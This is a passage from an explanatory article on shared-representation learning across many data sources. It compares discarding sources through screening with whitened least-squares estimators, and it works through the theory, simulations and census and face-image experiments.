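- the method of moments, an older approach that multiplies each example by itself

In one set of simulations, about 20 sources used the first three directions and about 80 used the other three, so the common directions were four times as strong as the rare ones. For all three estimators, a balanced subset chosen with knowledge of the groups gave a lower error than the full collection. Screening with estimated heads also consistently beat the full collection, and its advantage grew as the groups became more unequal.

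In the other set, each source drew its head from its own random distribution, without distinct groups. The way these distributions were constructed made the strongest direction only about twice as strong as the rest. Screening still helped, but less.

Further simulations varied the number of inputs, shared directions and sources. Screening the sources worked better than using all of them in every case, even when there were few. The version given the true heads performed best with more shared directions, which suggests that errors in the estimated heads reduce the benefit of screening in the practical version.

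The simulations are very noisy. With the stated settings and two groups, the true pattern accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in the labels, so the rare directions should be hard to recover with any method.

### Predicting income and detecting smiles

The first real dataset was ACSIncome, which has about 1.6 million US census records with ten features each. As in Li and colleagues' census experiments, the task was to predict who earns more than \$50,000 a year, and each state was a source. The second was a tenth of CelebA, about 20,000 photographs of celebrities, and each person was a source. The task was to detect smiles from 192 features that an existing vision network had extracted.

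After selecting the sources, Wang and colleagues trained a shared representation with FedRep, a federated method that gives each source its own head. They compared screening with choosing the same number of sources at random or by power-of-choice, which favours sources on which the model has a high training loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all sources, including those left out.

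| Sources used for training | Income | Smiles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.8 | 89.5 |
| Random selection | 71.2 | 88.3 |
| Loss-based selection | 73.0 | 89.8 |
| Screening, assuming $k=3$ | 73.4 | 90.0 |
| Screening, assuming $k=5$ | 73.9 | 90.3 |
| Screening, assuming $k=7$ | 74.2 | 90.5 |

Screening beat training on all the sources by up to 1.4 points on income and 1.0 on smiles. Random selection made both results worse, so the improvement came from the choice of sources, not just from using fewer. Wang and colleagues don't report how many sources they kept, so it is hard to tell how much good data one can discard in practice.

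The effect in the theory probably doesn't explain the income result. Each state has about 30,000 records on average and only ten features, which is enough data to estimate its coefficients very precisely, so the random error that screening is supposed to reduce should be negligible. Perhaps no small set of directions suits every state, and the selected states happened to produce a better compromise. The smile data are closer to the theory's setting, with far fewer examples and many more features.

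Wang and colleagues also repeated the income experiment with neural networks with one hidden layer. Screening raised accuracy from 79.91 to 80.13 per cent with 64 hidden units, and from 79.49 to 79.96 per cent with 256. With both networks, loss-based selection did slightly worse than using all the sources. Replacing the linear model with a network improved accuracy by about 7 points, while screening the sources for that network added less than half a point.

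## Whether a better estimator makes discarding unnecessary

The case for discarding most of the traffic towns relied on the guarantee for one estimator, the split-average method. With all the sources, this guarantee is weaker than the lower limit by a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda_1/\lambda_k}$. Niu and colleagues proved both results but couldn't close the gap, and they note that similar gaps remain in other statistical problems. Cai and colleagues have now closed the original gap for several models, with estimators that use every source and still reach the lower limit, up to a constant or logarithmic factor.

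### Rates that don't depend on the strongest direction

For linear regression, Cai and colleagues prove that the error of their estimator is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N\lambda_k}} + \frac{\sqrt{Md}}{N\lambda_k}$$

The lower limit has the same form, so no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The guarantee no longer includes $\lambda_1$, the strongest direction. Its second term equals the first divided by $\sqrt{n\lambda_k}$, so the first is larger whenever $n\lambda_k$ is above 1. With all 100 towns in the delivery example, $n\lambda_k$ is 5 and the two terms are 0.20 and 0.09, whereas the leading term of the old guarantee was 0.6.

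Cai and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme case in which all but one of the $M$ sources depend on one direction and the last source depends on a perpendicular one, so $\lambda_1 = 1-1/M$ and $\lambda_2 = 1/M$. The leading term of the old guarantee is about $\sqrt{dM/n}$, which grows with every source added in the common direction. The new leading term is $\sqrt{d/n}$, the error from estimating the last source's coefficients from its own $n$ examples.

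The table gives the sum of both terms for 20 inputs and 400 examples per source, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Sources | Old guarantee | New guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 50 | Above 1 | 0.30 |
| 400 | Above 1 | 0.45 |
| 1,600 | Above 1 | 0.67 |

The old guarantee is useless by 50 sources. The new one gets worse much more slowly, but the second term overtakes the first at about 400 sources, which is also the number of examples in each source.

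### Where the random error goes

Suppose source $i$ has true coefficients $\beta_i$ and the learner's estimate of them is off by a random error $e_i$. Multiplying the estimate by its own transpose gives

$$\beta_i\beta_i^\top + \left(\beta_i e_i^\top + e_i\beta_i^\top\right) + e_ie_i^\top$$

The learner sums these products over all sources and looks for the strongest directions. In a traffic town, $\beta_i$ points along the traffic index, so the terms in brackets tilt the estimated traffic index and barely affect the weather index. The old proof allowed for all of this error falling on the weather index. Cai and colleagues instead start from a 2018 inequality by Cai and Zhang, which lets them compare the error attached to each direction with the signal in that direction. The traffic index has signal from 90 towns, so it can tolerate more error.

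The last product, $e_ie_i^\top$, is noise multiplied by itself, and every source contributes to it, whichever index that source depends on. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the product's average doesn't change which directions are strongest. But the sum over sources also fluctuates randomly around its average, and these fluctuations, which grow with the square root of the number of sources, produce the second term of the rate.

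### The multitask lemma

The general result behind these rates, which Cai and colleagues call the multitask lemma, applies to many ways of summarising a source. The method has three steps:

1. Summarise each source's data as a list of $d$ numbers, such as its least-squares coefficients.
2. Stack the summaries as the rows of a matrix with $M$ rows and $d$ columns.
3. Take the $k$ directions in which the rows are strongest as the estimate of the shared subspace.

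If the noise in a summary has variance of at most about $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the error is at most a constant times

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{M\lambda_k}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_k}\sqrt{\frac{d}{M}} + \delta$$

A summary of $n$ examples usually has a noise variance of about $1/n$, and substituting this for $\sigma^2$ turns the first two terms into the rate above. The third term is

$$\delta = \frac{\lVert P\,\Sigma\,P_\perp\rVert}{\lambda_k}$$

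where $\Sigma$ is the average covariance of the summaries' errors, $P$ projects onto the shared subspace and $P_\perp$ projects onto everything outside it. $\delta$ is zero if errors inside the subspace are, on average, uncorrelated with errors outside it. Otherwise the noise tilts the estimate consistently in one direction. For a fixed $\lambda_k$, the first two terms shrink as the number of sources grows, but $\delta$ does not.

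The lemma also requires the weakest shared direction, with its noise included, to be stronger than the noisiest direction outside the subspace by at least a fixed fraction of $\lambda_k$. Without this gap, the learner could mistake noise for a shared feature.

### An error that more sources can't remove

Cai and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the harm from $\delta$ persists. Every source has two inputs, but the label depends only on the first, so the shared subspace is the line along the first axis. A least-squares fit summarises each source's data. If the inputs have a correlation of −0.5 in every source, the errors in the two fitted coefficients have a correlation of +0.5, so when the first coefficient is too high, the second tends to be too high as well.

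Let the true first coefficient be as large as its standard error. In units of the noise variance, the average product of a summary with itself approaches

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the far left is the signal and the next one is the noise. The strongest direction of their sum lies at an angle of

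$$\tfrac12\arctan(2\times 0.5) = 22.5^\circ$$

to the first axis, and the sine of this angle is about 0.38. Adding sources brings the average closer to this matrix, so the error settles at 0.38 however many sources there are.

The bias here arises because the errors in the two coefficients are correlated. If the errors were equally large but uncorrelated, the off-diagonal entries would be zero and the strongest direction would be exactly the first axis. The sources are all perfectly relevant, since they have the same coefficients. But the bias is large only because each source's signal is so weak. If the squared coefficient were ten times the noise variance, the same correlation would leave an error of about 0.05.

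### Whitening

The remedy is whitening, which rescales the summaries so that their average noise is equally strong in every direction. Let $X_i$ hold the inputs of source $i$. The learner first calculates

$$\hat S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\frac{X_i^\top X_i}{n}\right)^{-1}$$

which requires no labels. It multiplies each source's least-squares coefficients by $\hat S^{-1/2}$, finds the $k$ strongest directions and multiplies those by $\hat S^{1/2}$ to undo the rescaling. The average noise covariance after the first multiplication is the same in all directions, so $\delta$ is zero. A single source can still have correlated errors, because only the average matters.

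In the two-dimensional example, the first multiplication moves the signal to a different line and makes the noise equally strong in every direction. The signal's line is therefore the strongest, and the last multiplication moves that line back to the first axis.

The split-average method avoids this bias too. Niu and colleagues introduced the split after showing that unsplit averages don't generally recover the shared subspace when the inputs are correlated.

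However, their method doesn't always estimate the same subspace as whitened least squares. Averaging the product of label and input gives a source's coefficients multiplied by the covariance of its inputs. If this covariance differs between sources, these vectors may span a different subspace from the coefficients. Cai and colleagues point out that features based on that subspace could omit information that a new source needs.

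### Simulations with up to 204,800 sources

Cai and colleagues ran four sets of simulations, all with two shared directions. The first used the lone-source example with 20 inputs, 400 examples per source and between 50 and 1,600 sources. The error of the whitened estimator grew far more slowly than the old formula predicts and followed the new formula more closely. They scaled both formulas' curves to match the first result, so the comparison covers only how fast the error grows.

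The second varied the strength of the weaker direction, using 50,000 sources with 1,000 examples each. In theory, doubling $\lambda_2$ halves the error when $n\lambda_2$ is below 1 and divides it by $\sqrt2$ when it is above 1. The fitted slopes on a logarithmic scale were −0.91 and −0.54, close to the predicted −1 and −0.5.

The third simulation used logistic regression with 4,000 sources. Strengthening the common direction reduced the error at first and then hardly changed it, while strengthening the rare direction reduced it substantially. The total stayed at 4,000 because sources added in the common direction replaced sources whose labels didn't depend on the inputs. The simulation therefore shows that a strong common direction does no harm in itself, but it doesn't test whether increasing the number of sources does harm.

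The last comparison was between least squares with and without whitening when the useful inputs were correlated with useless ones. Each source had 40 examples with 20 inputs each. As the number of sources rose from 200 to 204,800, the error without whitening approached 0.2004, while the error with whitening fell to 0.0054.

### Sources with few examples

Whitened least squares needs at least as many examples per source as there are inputs, and no input or combination of inputs can be close to constant within a source. The proof that the rate is optimal requires $n$ to be at least a constant multiple of $d$, and $k$ to be at least a constant multiple of $\log M$.

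These conditions rule out the simulations in which Wang and colleagues tested screening, because most sources in those simulations had fewer examples than inputs. The split-average method needs only two examples per source.

Another theorem of Cai and colleagues covers small sources. It concerns labels of the form

$$y = g(x^\top\beta_i) + \varepsilon$$

where $g$ can be nonlinear and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The summary is the average of label times input, which the learner can calculate from any number of examples. Such inputs look the same from every direction, so a source's errors have no systematic tilt out of the shared subspace. $\delta$ is therefore zero without whitening.

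Linear regression is the case $g(u) = u$. The theorem's minimum sample size then works out at one example per source. The price is a logarithmic factor

$$L = \log\left(\frac{enM}{\lambda_k}\right)$$

with $e$ the base of natural logarithms. The first term of the rate is multiplied by $\sqrt L$ and the second by $L$. In the delivery example, $L$ is about 12, compared with a factor of about 620 in the older guarantee. The matching lower limit requires $n$ to be at least a constant multiple of $k$, not of $d$.

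The sharper theory therefore extends to sources with fewer examples than inputs, up to logarithmic factors, if the inputs are standard normal and the sources are the same size. The split-average method uses almost the same summary but calculates it separately for each half of the data. This suggests that much of the old gap came from the proof rather than a weakness of the estimator, although Cai and colleagues don't analyse the split version.

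For tasks with yes-or-no labels, such as predicting income or detecting smiles, the same summary achieves the optimal rate without the logarithm. With logistic regression, the upper bound holds with as few as two examples per source, again for standard normal inputs.

### All the sources or a balanced subset

Cai and colleagues don't discuss source screening, so any comparison with it is an inference from the formulas. In the delivery example, the two terms of the sharper rate are as follows.

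| Towns used | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Balanced 20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Wang and colleagues prove their optimality theorem for $n\lambda_k \ge 1$. In that range the second term is never larger than the first, so discarding sources can't improve the sum by more than a factor of two. They show that a balanced subset achieves the best possible rate, but the full collection also achieves it with a suitable estimator.

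Discarding can then make predictions worse. If we count only the first term, discarding no longer helps new weather towns, but it still makes the excess risk for new traffic towns about ten times as high.

Screening helps more when $n\lambda_k$ is below 1. In the lone-source example with 1,600 sources, the sharper formula gives 0.67 for the full collection, while a learner that kept only the lone source and one other would get about 0.24. Abundant sources can therefore do harm even with whitening, because each one adds noise multiplied by itself.

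This doesn't contradict the claim that the rate is optimal, because the lower limit applies to the hardest collection of sources with a given $\lambda_k$. When $n\lambda_k$ is small, the proof for nonlinear models uses a collection in which every source depends only slightly on each shared direction, so there is no informative subset to keep. The lone-source example is easier because one source depends entirely on the rare direction. With 400 examples and 20 inputs, that source would also be easy to find, since the two directions are at right angles and the typical error in a source's coefficients is about 0.22.

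The two-group screening simulations are also in this range. After rescaling the inputs to unit variance, $n\lambda_k$ is only about 0.13. The rate is above 1 for both the full collection and a balanced subset, so it can't predict the actual errors. But the second term is larger, and keeping about 40 of the 100 sources would reduce it by roughly 37 per cent, which may be why screening helped.

Giving common sources less weight could work better than discarding them, as with the readings from the cheap scale. If each traffic town counts as one ninth of a weather town, the two indexes become equally strong. By a rough calculation, the second term is then 0.03, slightly below the 0.04 for the balanced subset, and the traffic index stays as precise as with all 90 towns. The company would still have to find out which towns depend on which index.

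Wang and colleagues also considered reweighting. They explain that the existing proofs don't apply to it, because the weights change how random errors average out, and that suitable weights may not exist for every collection. They tried reweighting on the income data with a neural network, giving less weight to the states that overlapped most with others. They suggest that it may reduce noise compared with removing sources.

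### Sources that share features only approximately

The sharper theory assumes that the correct answers depend only on the shared directions. Suppose the answers in the traffic towns also depend slightly on a third index, such as road gradient, with a coefficient of 0.4 in half of those towns and −0.4 in the other half. Across all 100 towns, this index has a strength of $0.9\times0.4^2 = 0.144$, compared with 0.1 for the weather. A learner that estimates two directions would recover traffic and gradient and miss the weather, however many records each town had.

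In the balanced subset of 20 towns, the gradient's strength falls to 0.08 and the weather's rises to 0.5, so the learner would find the weather index. It could also find the index using all the towns if it were allowed three directions instead of two. The harm in this example comes from limited capacity, and whitening would not prevent it.

Cai and colleagues leave open when pooling helps or hurts if sources share their features only approximately, though they expect this to depend particularly on mismatches along weak directions. Their theory also assumes that the learner knows $k$. In practice, the learner would have to distinguish weak shared directions from noise, and choosing too small a $k$ would lose a rare direction even with plenty of data.

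The theorems also require the same number of examples from every source. Cai and colleagues suggest that sources of unequal size would need weights reflecting how much information each one provides, but they don't work out those weights. The split-average guarantee allows sources of unequal size, though it still depends on $\lambda_1$.

The theorems also do not apply to the usual methods for training shared representations. For the income and smile data, Wang and colleagues used FedRep, which learns the representation through repeated training steps instead of extracting it from a matrix of summaries. A deep network has no fixed list of coefficients for each source that could be whitened in the same way. Screening could therefore still improve such a model even when a better estimator would make it unnecessary in linear regression. None of the three estimators in the screening simulations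 was whitened least squares, and the whitening simulations did not include a screened subset, so no experiment compares the two approaches directly.
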